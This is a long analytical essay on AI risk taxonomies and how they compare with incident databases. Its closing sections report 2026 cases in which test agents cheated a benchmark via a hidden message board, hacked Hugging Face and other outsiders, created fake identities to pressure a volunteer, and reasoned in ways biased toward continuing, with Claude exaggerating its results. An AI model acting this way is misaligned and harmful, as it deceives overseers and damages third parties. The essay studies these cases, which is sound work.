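Some of OWASP's sponsors also help write its lists. The head of the security company NeuralTrust called the company one of the "sponsors and contributors" of OWASP's list for AI agents (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). A company in this position can influence a list directly, although the statement includes no example of an entry that NeuralTrust wrote or changed.

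The MIT and OWASP lists have different funders, so shared funding does not explain why they agree. A stronger case for shared funding would need grant records showing that one donor supported several groups of list writers, and some sign that the donor's priorities affected their categories.

### Two research communities

Researchers who study the harms of AI tend to belong to one of two communities. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, while AI safety researchers work on making systems reliable and controllable, including more capable systems that don't exist yet. If the two communities rarely work together, they should be less likely than colleagues to make the same mistakes.

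Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They selected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and labelled each by whether it used safety keywords, ethics keywords or both. Only 9.5% used both. They also report that, among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between people on the same side.

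Other results in the study suggest that the separation is only partial. About half of these authors (2,328 of 4,564) had used keywords from both sides. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, below the 21.5% the researchers would expect if the labels were random.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the communities fragile, because a few well-connected authors provide most of them. The top 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest routes between the two sides, and this share fell to zero when the researchers removed the 100 best-connected people. But when the labels were shuffled at random, the share started at 53% and also fell to zero. The fragility therefore seems to come mainly from how co-authorship networks are built rather than from a split between ethics and safety.

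In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what the AI ethics and safety communities write about instead of who works with whom. They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of research groups and individual researchers. One of the two researchers read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three categories.

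Some risks appeared almost entirely on one side. Ethics papers covered automated decisions that people have no way to challenge, and data collected without consent. Safety papers covered AI systems that collude or improve themselves. Seven kinds of risk appeared on both sides, including malicious use, poor governance, unreliable benchmarks and systems that nobody can explain.

The language of the two sets of papers has also become more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform, may be part of the reason.

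This study is not fully independent of the lists either. Its six headings for ethics risks come from the 2022 Weidinger taxonomy, which was also the starting point for the MIT Repository's domains. Kasirzadeh is also in the Safety Report's writing group.

### Agreement across the divide

Agreement between an ethics list and a safety list should count for more than agreement between two safety lists. In the earlier example of partial copying, the second author copied half the time, so finding the same entry on that author's list multiplied the odds that the danger was serious by only 1.33.

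Suppose an author in the other community copies only a tenth of the time, and otherwise lists 60% of serious dangers and 20% of minor ones, as before. The second list will repeat the entry with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 if the danger is serious and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 if it is minor. A repeat therefore multiplies the odds that the danger is serious by about 2.3. Nobody has measured the real rates of copying, but the ranking holds as long as people copy less from the other community than from their own.

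By this standard, malicious use is one of the better-supported categories. But ethics researchers have covered it only briefly, and mostly since 2024. They may have been responding to deepfakes and other new abuses, which would make their agreement valuable evidence, or they may have picked up the subject from safety researchers.

Ethics researchers and safety researchers both list unexplainable systems as a risk, but they agree less than the shared heading suggests. Ethics researchers worry that people affected by a decision will get no useful explanation of it, while safety researchers want to inspect a model's inner workings so they can monitor and control it. Solving either problem could leave the other unsolved.

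The separation between the communities may also affect what official reports cover. Roytburg and Miller write that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, citing the 2025 Safety Report as an example. The criticism is unfair to the 2025 edition, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It fits the 2026 edition better, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

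The writing group changed as well. Deborah Raji and Hoda Heidari, who are known for research on algorithmic bias and fairness, helped write the interim edition but not the 2026 edition. Their absence may be a result of the narrower scope rather than its cause. The 2026 writers say that they narrowed the report after extensive consultation, and that it should complement a United Nations panel's work on broader concerns. The omission of bias is therefore a division of labour, and does not suggest that the writers now consider bias less serious.

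### A small pool of experts

Some overlap among the writers is normal in a young field. Few people have both technical knowledge of the most capable models and experience of writing policy, so governments that need advice will often ask the same people. The leaders of the Code's safety chapter described the market for top AI experts interested in working for governments as "extremely tight". A rule against appointing anyone who had worked on another list would exclude people who know which tests work and which categories caused trouble last time.

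People who write several of the lists may also agree with their earlier work because it was right. Someone who has spent years testing models for dangerous capabilities should name similar dangers in each document, unless new evidence changes their mind. Using different categories each time would make the lists look more independent without making them more accurate.

The shortage of experts is limited, though. Roytburg and Miller counted 9,634 authors whose conference papers were purely about safety, including 1,233 with at least two papers. Many of them work on narrow technical problems and would have little to contribute to a general list of risks. But clearly more researchers are qualified than the few who appear on several lists, and organisers could appoint some of the others without lowering their standards.

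The overlap also includes people who assess the lists. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter of the 2026 Safety Report, co-wrote the Delphi study, and helped grade the twelve company frameworks. Working on one project probably improved Murray's work on the others. But the projects are less independent than they would be with different people, and a danger that Murray overlooked could be missing from all three.

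An expert's knowledge deserves full weight, but it should be counted only once, however many documents the expert works on. A large team can add further evidence if its members check each other's claims, but the number of names on a document is a poor guide to how many people endorse a category in it. The Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, and its contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who are known for scepticism about predictions of AI catastrophe.

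Better drafting records would help readers tell shared knowledge from repetition. The European Commission promised to give participants minutes of its workshops with AI companies. If those minutes showed who proposed a category, what evidence they offered and who objected, readers could judge the evidence instead of counting the documents that list the category.

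## How the lists compare with recorded incidents

Researchers can check risk lists against records of actual harm without knowing who wrote the lists or what they copied. If the writers were responding to events, the risks they write about most should bear some resemblance to the harms people report. Rao and colleagues made a detailed comparison of this kind in 2025 using the AI Incident Database, which by that January held 869 incidents based on 4,406 media reports.

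### Developers, researchers and the news

Rao and colleagues compared the incidents with 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards on Hugging Face and with 967 risks from the MIT Repository, which they used to represent researchers' concerns. The model card total counts a copied warning every time it appears. They compared all three sets using the Repository's seven domains. The Repository's team had already labelled its risks by hand, and GPT-4o labelled the incidents and the risks from the model cards.

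The last two columns of the table give the gaps between the shares, in percentage points.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents | Gap between researchers and incidents | Gap between developers and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and system failure | 81% | 40% | 51% | 11 | 30 |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% | 5 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% | 7 | 3 |
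| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% | 4 | 5 |
| Human-computer interaction | Under 1% | 7% | 2% | 5 | 1 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% | 14 | 3 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46 | 60 |

The first row combines two domains. Discrimination and toxicity make up 44% of developers' risks and 27% of incidents, and system failures make up 37% of developers' risks and 24% of incidents. Together, the two domains make up 40% of researchers' risks, since the other five account for 60%.

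Developers mostly warn about faults they can see while building and testing a model. One model card lists trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and another lists a bias towards female anime characters. Researchers give much more space to effects on society. Concentrated power, inequality, environmental damage and the devaluation of human work each make up 2% to 4% of the risks researchers list, but no more than 0.3% of those developers list.

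The incidents include far more deception than the developers' warnings do. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants to Canada. Within the privacy domain, attacks on AI systems and leaks of private data each make up 6% of the risks researchers list, but leaks make up 7% of incidents and attacks only 1%. The small share of attacks fits the low count of prompt injections in OWASP's data.

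Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is strong for developers on malicious use, where the gap is 18 points. It is weaker for researchers, partly because people labelled their risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When the team tested GPT-4o on the Repository's own risks, it disagreed with the human coders by putting 32 extra risks under malicious use and 26 under misinformation, or about three points each. If it treated the incidents the same way, this difference could explain up to half of the researchers' combined 12-point gap in these two domains.

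### How far apart they are

Total variation distance puts the whole difference between two sets of shares into one number. It is half the sum of the absolute gaps:

d = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of domain i in one set and qᵢ is its share in the other. The formula halves the sum because each point that moves between domains is counted twice, as a loss in one and a gain in the other. For researchers and incidents, the distance is 46/2 = 23 points, so 23 of every 100 risks in the researchers' set would have to move to a different domain for the shares to match. For developers and incidents, it is 60/2 = 30 points. Chance cannot explain either distance, because two random samples of about 900 from the same mix of risks would typically differ by only about four points.

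Merging two domains can hide differences between them. This doesn't affect the developers' result, because their share is higher than the incidents' share in both domains. The researchers' distance could be higher than 23. It would be about 25 if system failures made up 26% of their risks, as they do in the Repository's current version.

Developers' warnings differ from researchers' by about 45 points, more than either group's warnings differ from the recorded incidents. Both sets of warnings fall under the same seven headings, but with very different emphasis. This must be partly because a model card describes a single model, usually one that generates or processes text, so its author has little reason to discuss inequality.

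### Entries in a list are not forecasts

These gaps don't measure how wrong anyone was, because shares of incidents count events, while shares of the Repository count entries in lists. The number of entries depends on how finely an author divides a subject. An author who lists bias in hiring, lending, policing and medicine separately, but nuclear war only once, doesn't necessarily think bias is four times as likely.

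Even if authors could predict future incidents, the share of entries on each risk would not match its share of incidents, because a list needs to name each risk only once. If they were certain that 90% of next year's incidents would be scams, they would still write only one or two entries about scams. The list might be very useful despite this mismatch.

The developers' shares include copied warnings, so they come closer to measuring how often users see a warning than how many developers thought about it.

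A fairer test would use the authors' forecasts of how many incidents of each kind will occur. The MIT Delphi study's severity ratings are closer to such forecasts than a count of entries is, although a serious risk may also be rare. Until somebody collects the forecasts, the distances show how the lists and the databases differ in emphasis, and a large gap is a reason to look more closely.

### The incidents keep changing

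An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues (2024), which Rao and colleagues summarise, sorted the same database differently, by whether each harm arose from a system's capabilities, from people's interaction with the system, or from its wider effects on society. Most incidents arose from people's interaction with the system. The most common harms were to human autonomy and integrity, or involved toxic content and how AI represents people. The two studies share two authors and a labelling method, so they are not independent, but both suggest that testing a model in isolation would miss many of the harms reported in the news.

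Newer counts come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which began with a tool Simon Mylius built to label the whole database with a language model. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used the Repository's risk categories and based its severity ratings on CSET's harm framework. An early set of labels, still on the AI Incident Database's website, covers 988 incidents, with 29% under malicious use, 26% under system failure, 22% under discrimination and 11% under misinformation. If discrimination and system failure are again merged, along with the two smallest domains, these shares are about seven points from those of Rao and colleagues. Some of that distance must come from the additional incidents and some from the change of classifier.

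Malicious use has grown since then. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious use, ahead of system failure at 22%. For incidents reported for 2025, the share from malicious use is 57%. The total variation distance between two sets of shares is at least as large as the gap in any one category. So if malicious use still makes up 17% of researchers' risks, their distance from the 2025 incidents is at least 40 points, compared with 23 points from the older collection.

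The same list can therefore look fairly accurate or badly out of date depending on the year. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to unreliable systems fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents. Many of the documents in the Repository appeared before these tools were good enough to fool a victim's relatives, so the gap the researchers found may partly be a time lag. Comparing older documents with newer ones would help to settle this. If the newer ones give more space to fraud, they were probably written in response to events.

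TIME wrote in January 2026 that reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports about human-computer interaction rose. The interaction reports include cases where people developed delusions while using ChatGPT. Socioeconomic and environmental harm has stayed rare. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists no more than three such incidents in any year from 2015 to 2025.

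The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor that automatically finds incidents in the world's news. By September 2026 it had counted about 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the number of records in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and groups the themes by whether their share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent. The paper is explicitly a study of media attention, so a falling share could mean that a harm has become rarer, that other harms have grown faster, or that editors have lost interest.

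### How a harm gets into a database

A harm usually reaches these databases only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and tells a journalist. People who lose their savings to a fake video eventually find out, but job applicants rejected by a hiring program may never learn that software scored them. One record added in mid-2026 concerns an allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants for employers. A practice like that could affect many people before anyone records it.

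Differences in detection can reverse the apparent importance of two harms. Suppose fraud and unfair automated decisions were equally common, but databases recorded one fraud in 100 and one unfair decision in 1,000. Fraud would then make up 91% of the records for the two harms. Nobody knows the real rates, but the MIT team warns in slides published by NIST that most incidents of harm from AI are not reported.

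Editors also influence the mix of recorded incidents by deciding where to look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 records added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. Reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, to search the local press, working back through older stories. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 new records on political influence concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Without that search, the political group would have been less than half the size. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

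The search was still worthwhile, because these events had received little attention abroad. An English-speaking editor can easily miss all the incidents from a particular country, or all those reported in a particular language. In the previous three months Atherton had searched Balkan newspapers and fact-checking sites for overlooked cases. The results included fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria dating from 2024, so the number of scams recorded for 2024 rose in 2026.

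Public submissions add another bias. Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, where volunteer editors review it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the site ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more reports. This probably improves coverage, but a few contributors with a particular interest could change the shares. The OECD's automated monitor avoids that problem but has others. For example, it classified an anonymous, unverified account of job losses as an incident because the text clearly linked them to AI.

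The databases also differ in what they count. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. AIAAIC, an independent repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems, accepts events that could have caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem whether to count a repeated failure as one incident or many, which affects every share in this section.

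Recent records on the AI Incident Database's home page include a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, and a driverless bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. Each counts as one incident. Counting victims instead would give fraud far more weight, while counting only physical collisions would exclude it.

Slow harms may never be recorded as incidents. A gradual rise in inequality, unlike a crash, has no specific date or place, and AI would be only one of its causes. Rao and colleagues regard researchers' attention to society-wide harms as forward-looking because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. That may be right, but the incident data cannot support it, because we would expect a low count whether these harms are real but slow or simply rare.

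Evidence about jobs or the environment has to come from other sources, such as employment surveys and electricity records. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined this problem by searching the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for incidents involving workers. A more focused search can also find more of these incidents. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, analysed 1,524 reports of incidents in which AI performed tasks in 12 industries. But those reports concern things going wrong at work and would not show how many jobs had disappeared.

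These biases work in both directions. Unfair decisions often go undetected, so developers' heavy emphasis on discrimination may be more sensible than the incident counts imply. A scam with thousands of victims counts as one incident, so fraud may be even more important than it looks. The gap on malicious use is the finding most likely to hold up, because developers give it a 4% share and every classification of the database puts its share of incidents far higher.

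### Two experts and ten incidents

Weighting incidents by severity would make the comparison more meaningful, since an incident involving a stone wall would no longer count the same as one with 20,000 victims. It would also require people to agree on how severe each incident was. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of such agreement. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read reports of ten incidents, including at least one from each of the seven domains, and classified each incident by severity, legal risk level, cause, domain and subdomain.

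The study measured agreement on severity and legal risk with a quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the difference between two reviewers' ratings. If they rate a harm 1 and 4, the score falls nine times as much as if they rate it 2 and 3.

Agreement between the reviewers was 0.31 on severity, conventionally called "fair", and 0.56 on the risk levels of the EU AI Act, which is "moderate". The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, because each reviewer judged ten types of harm for every incident. The EU AI Act figure is based on only ten, so changing one or two of them could move it a lot. The reviewers could use only news reports, and gaps in those reports probably contributed to the disagreement.

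Eight language models then did the same task, and the study compared their answers with labels the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. Four models did worse than chance on legal risk. After the team clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two people on all five schemes.

A model can equal the human baseline and still do worse than either human reviewer. The models' scores compare a model with the final agreed labels, while the human score compares the two reviewers' choices before they had talked. Suppose the reviewers chose the same domain for six incidents out of ten and each won half of the arguments about the rest. Each would then match the agreed labels on eight incidents, but a model would need to match only six to equal the human baseline. The team also improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which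 it measured the improvement, and it plans to test them on new ones.

Changing a classifier's instructions can change the share of AI incidents it labels high-risk, even if no new incidents occur. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's overview classed 35% of incidents as high-risk under the EU AI Act when the collection held roughly 1,200. A later page from the Initiative gives 26%. By then the Tracker covered 1,600 incidents, according to the Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Both shares work out at about 420 high-risk incidents, although the collection had grown by nearly 400. It is very unlikely that almost none of the new incidents was high-risk, so the classifier probably reclassified many of the old ones.

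### Using the lists' own categories

Even with better labelling, these comparisons would share a more basic problem with OWASP's, because their categories came from the lists being tested. Rao and colleagues and the MIT Tracker both require their language models to assign every incident to one of the Repository's seven domains, with no option for "none of these". The results can therefore show that a domain receives too much or too little attention, but not that the list is missing one.

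Rao and colleagues also sorted the model cards with the 2023 version of the Weidinger taxonomy, which has no domain for system failures. They put risks that fitted nowhere else under representation and toxicity. That category's share was more than 62%, compared with 44% for discrimination and toxicity when the same warnings were sorted with the Repository's scheme. Somebody who saw only the Weidinger result could have concluded that developers write mostly about bias.

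The share of harms that seem to involve human autonomy also depends on which list defines the categories. Harm to human autonomy and integrity was one of the two most common kinds in the study by Velázquez and colleagues, but the Repository's scheme puts loss of human autonomy under human-computer interaction, which accounted for only 2% of incidents. The comparison is imperfect because the two categories have different boundaries and the later study included newer incidents.

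Broad definitions can also make it unclear what a count includes. The MIT Tracker's overview places 329 of its 426 malicious incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. On the AI Incident Database's website, the definition of this category also covers plagiarism and the creation of humiliating or sexual images. A teenager's fake nude picture of a classmate would therefore count, though it isn't fraud in the ordinary sense. Atherton groups these cases separately for May to July 2026, with 27 records of scams and 12 of synthetic sexual abuse.

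The same groups show that an editor who starts from the incidents may sort them into different categories from those in the lists. One group has 19 records of false material in court filings, journalism and official documents, such as invented legal citations. In the Repository, a case like this could fall under misinformation, overreliance or unreliable performance, but for a court it is a single problem whatever the cause. Atherton's groups are informal and reflect what the database had been collecting, so they give only a hint of what a classification independent of the lists might look like.

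### Taxonomies that start from incidents

Several researchers found existing taxonomies too remote from events and built their own from incidents. Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) object in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* that many aren't based on real incidents. They sorted 202 privacy and ethical incidents by the stage of an AI system's life at which they arose, and recorded who was responsible. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann used reports from the AI Incident Database to identify six ways in which deploying AI leads to harm. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme records what a system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it marks each label as "known" or "potential", so that readers can tell an established cause from a guess.

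AIAAIC's taxonomy is the closest to a general list of harms. It draws on more than 2,000 incidents, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), and emphasizes harm to people who never used the system responsible. Rao and colleagues add that it was written for the general public and includes physical and psychological harm as categories. The Repository has no domain for either, because its headings describe the source of the problem rather than what happened to the victim. A robot injuring a worker would fall under system failure, and a chatbot encouraging self-harm would fall under toxic content or overreliance.

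This makes agreement between the two hard to count. They are also not fully independent, because Golpayegani and Pandit, who helped write the AIAAIC taxonomy, have contributed to the literature on AI risk, and their co-authors had surely read some of it.

Popchanovska and colleagues came closer to a blind test, although they studied responses to incidents rather than the risks themselves. They started from another MIT taxonomy, which sorts 831 safeguards from 13 published frameworks into 23 subcategories. They collected 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and used a language model to extract what people did after each incident. They then used the model to generate categories from those actions alone. They compared these categories with the MIT taxonomy only afterwards, and set aside the ones that did not match.

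The unmatched proposals led to nine new subcategories, including court action, compensation and outright denial. These account for 37% to 42% of all labels, depending on the database, and at least three quarters of the classified entries contain one or more of them. A list compiled from literature had left out much of what happens after an AI system causes harm.

The result exaggerates the failure somewhat. The MIT taxonomy sets out what organisations should do to reduce risk, so its compilers had no reason to include denial. News reports also cover lawsuits more than engineering work, which companies usually do in private. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge both points. Some of their new subcategories also partly overlap with old ones. The same procedure could still be a useful test of the Repository's risk categories.

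Agreement between incident-based taxonomies would need the same scrutiny as agreement between lists. Hoffmann and the MIT Tracker both use the AI Incident Database, and an event in that database may also appear in AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove such duplicates. All three collections depend heavily on the press, so a harm that journalists overlook could be missing from every taxonomy built on these collections. Insurance claims or hospital records would provide a more independent check because they do not depend on press coverage.

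## Severe risks that were listed before they happened

Insurance claims and hospital records could reveal harms that journalists miss, but they can't include disasters that haven't happened. Some of the most serious entries in AI risk lists, such as a pandemic started with a chatbot's help, have no known incidents, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What an empty record can rule out

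Suppose a kind of disaster happens on average λ times a year, and one disaster does not make another more likely. The probability of seeing none in n years is then e^(−λn). By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out therefore satisfies:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n comparable periods without an event, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n per period, at 95% confidence.

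| Years without an event | Highest rate still possible | Chance of an event next year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year | 95% |
| 4 | 3 every 4 years | 53% |
| 20 | 3 every 20 years | 14% |
| 100 | 3 a century | 3% |
| 300 | 1 a century | 1% |

ChatGPT has been public for four years, and there is no known case of anyone using an AI model to cause a pandemic. That record alone doesn't rule out an average of three such events every four years. Such a high rate is implausible because biological attacks were very rare before AI, and four years without a known case add little to that argument.

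The periods also have to be comparable. The models of 2022 could do far less than those of late 2026, so the early years are weak evidence about the risk now. If only the last six months are comparable, n is 0.5 and the rule gives an upper limit of six events a year.

A small sample can easily miss rare events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had a 96% chance of including none of the six. The rule of three would then have put the upper limit on the rate at three in 1,000, about 70 times the rate Anthropic found.

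### Why a rare risk can outweigh a common one

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose AI-assisted scams hit 10,000 people a year and cost each of them $50,000, or $500 million in total. Suppose also that an AI-run attack on a country's payment systems would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The attack's expected loss is $1 billion a year, twice that of the scams. But in most years, an incident database would contain thousands of scams and no such attack.

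The order reverses if the chance of the attack is below 0.5%, and a few years without an attack cannot show whether it is. Four years without one are 96% likely if the annual chance is 1%, and 99.6% likely if it is 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, observing those four years multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by about 0.96, which barely changes them.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can make a category look important by multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss. Imagined catastrophes could then outrank harms that have occurred. The probability needs evidence, and one source is whether earlier warnings came true.

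### Three early warnings

Cyberattack, loss of control and biological weapons appeared on lists well before there was much evidence of harm from them. The table gives an early entry for each, though not necessarily the first. In 1965, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about the problem of keeping a superintelligent machine under control.

| Category | Early entry | Evidence at the time |
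|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yampolskiy's taxonomy, 2016 | Theory, and simple programs that exploited flaws in their tasks |
| Cyberattack | The first Weidinger taxonomy, 2021 | Warnings that AI coding tools could make malicious software cheaper to write |
| Biological weapons | OpenAI's report on GPT-4, March 2023 | The judgement of experts who had tried the model |

Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which an AI player learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

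People often confuse the three kinds of evidence that have appeared since then. The first is harm in the world, which affects someone who had no part in a test. The second is behaviour in a test, which is what a model does when researchers give it the opportunity. The third is measured capability, which is a score on a set of tasks. A high score does not mean that anyone will use the ability or that the model will use it unasked.

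### Cyberattack

All three kinds of evidence exist for cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of decisions in each campaign. That estimate comes only from Anthropic, which had the logs. Claude also exaggerated its successes, for example by claiming to have found passwords that did not work. People also used Claude in the 2026 attack on Mexican government agencies.

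AI models' measured hacking ability has risen quickly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that no model could complete the expert-level hacking exercises set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) before April 2025, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. A simulation may lack a real company's alarms and security staff, so these scores don't show how often real attacks would succeed.

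The 2021 warning was therefore right, but it was an easy prediction, since criminals try out most new kinds of software. Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 paper on extreme risks made a riskier prediction. Its entry on cyber-offence described a model that could find flaws in a system, exploit them, and decide what to do once inside, which is much closer to what Anthropic reported two and a half years later.

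### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

In 2026, several organisations found that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked outsiders during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face on July 21. Anthropic then searched its own logs and announced three incidents, adding a fourth in September. AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people, as its *Incident Report* explains. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions a similar admission by Meta.

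| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the internet | Agents got around the controls | Open by mistake, although the instructions said there was none | Deliberately allowed |
| Extent | Many agents working together | Four incidents in seven runs | 19 unapproved actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Effect on outsiders | Agents took limited private data from Hugging Face | Models broke into real organisations' systems | AISI found no real-world harm |
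| How it came to light | A security alert | A search of old logs | A security alert |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a very difficult test from OpenAI that required them to break into software. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised in a shared file store. Some agents looked for answers on other companies' systems. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the agents continued. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's grading program would have accepted. They kept going because a published version of the test also checked how the answer had been found, which OpenAI's version did not.

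The episode fits the first half of the usual definition of loss of control, since the agents acted outside the direction of the people responsible for them. The second half, that people cannot readily stop the system, fits less well. When OpenAI rebuilt the file store in July, it cleared the message board without understanding what the board was for, and agents soon made a new one. But once staff realised what was happening, they began shutting down the test runs, and OpenAI does not report that the agents resisted. The main failure was in detection, since a team at OpenAI had seen agents using the board in late May, about seven weeks before the alert that led to the discovery.

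Anthropic has changed its interpretation of its own incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had not gone against what their developers wanted. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which usually described the targets as part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards whatever let the model carry on, and that the models had been reckless.

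An experiment on the most serious case supports the later view. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real computers installed. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

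The same model, Mythos 5, took most of the unapproved actions AISI found. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting the code, but the volunteer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unapproved actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs.

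The other five models in AISI's test had no such incidents, but they had only 44 runs between them. By the rule of three, their average rate could still be as high as 3/44, or about 7%, more than twice the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, so their record is weak evidence that they are safer. A follow-up experiment also suggests that the problem extends beyond one model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in simulated situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

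AISI cautions that its researchers had switched off filters that normally block hacking, that some misconfigured tasks seemed to have no permitted solution, and that nobody knows how often models would do this elsewhere. AISI (2026) still treats the behaviour as a failure of both alignment and security.

### How good were the predictions?

The 2016 entry on loss of control was too broad to earn much credit, because it covered almost any system that became dangerous by itself. The 2023 list of nine dangerous capabilities was more specific. Its entries on cyber-offence, deception, and persuasion and manipulation match the events of 2026 well. The MIT Repository also added its subdomain on interactions between AI systems before agents at OpenAI began sharing discoveries.

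Two other entries fit less well. Self-proliferation, in which a model copies itself onto other computers, played no part in Anthropic's incidents. The closest recent evidence is from June 2026. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers showed that openly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next, and adapt its strategy as it spread. The entry on situational awareness was about the danger of models that could tell when they were being tested. In Anthropic's incidents the danger was nearly the reverse, because models kept concluding they were in a test after they had reached the real world.

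The lists may have helped cause these events. Companies test models for hacking because cyberattack is on their lists, and a model that has been told to break into something and lacks its usual safeguards may well attack the wrong target. This is a good reason not to treat the incidents as a sample of ordinary use, but it does not explain conduct that went beyond the task, such as inventing identities to deceive a volunteer.

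The incidents are also more independent than the reports about them. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its logs, but the logs already contained the incidents, the earliest from January, so the companies' agreement about what happened is not simply copying. But the companies share training methods and kinds of test, which may cause their models to fail in similar ways.

### Below the reporting threshold

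Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, which probably explains the decision. An official count based on that rule would have been zero for a month in which agents broke into several companies.

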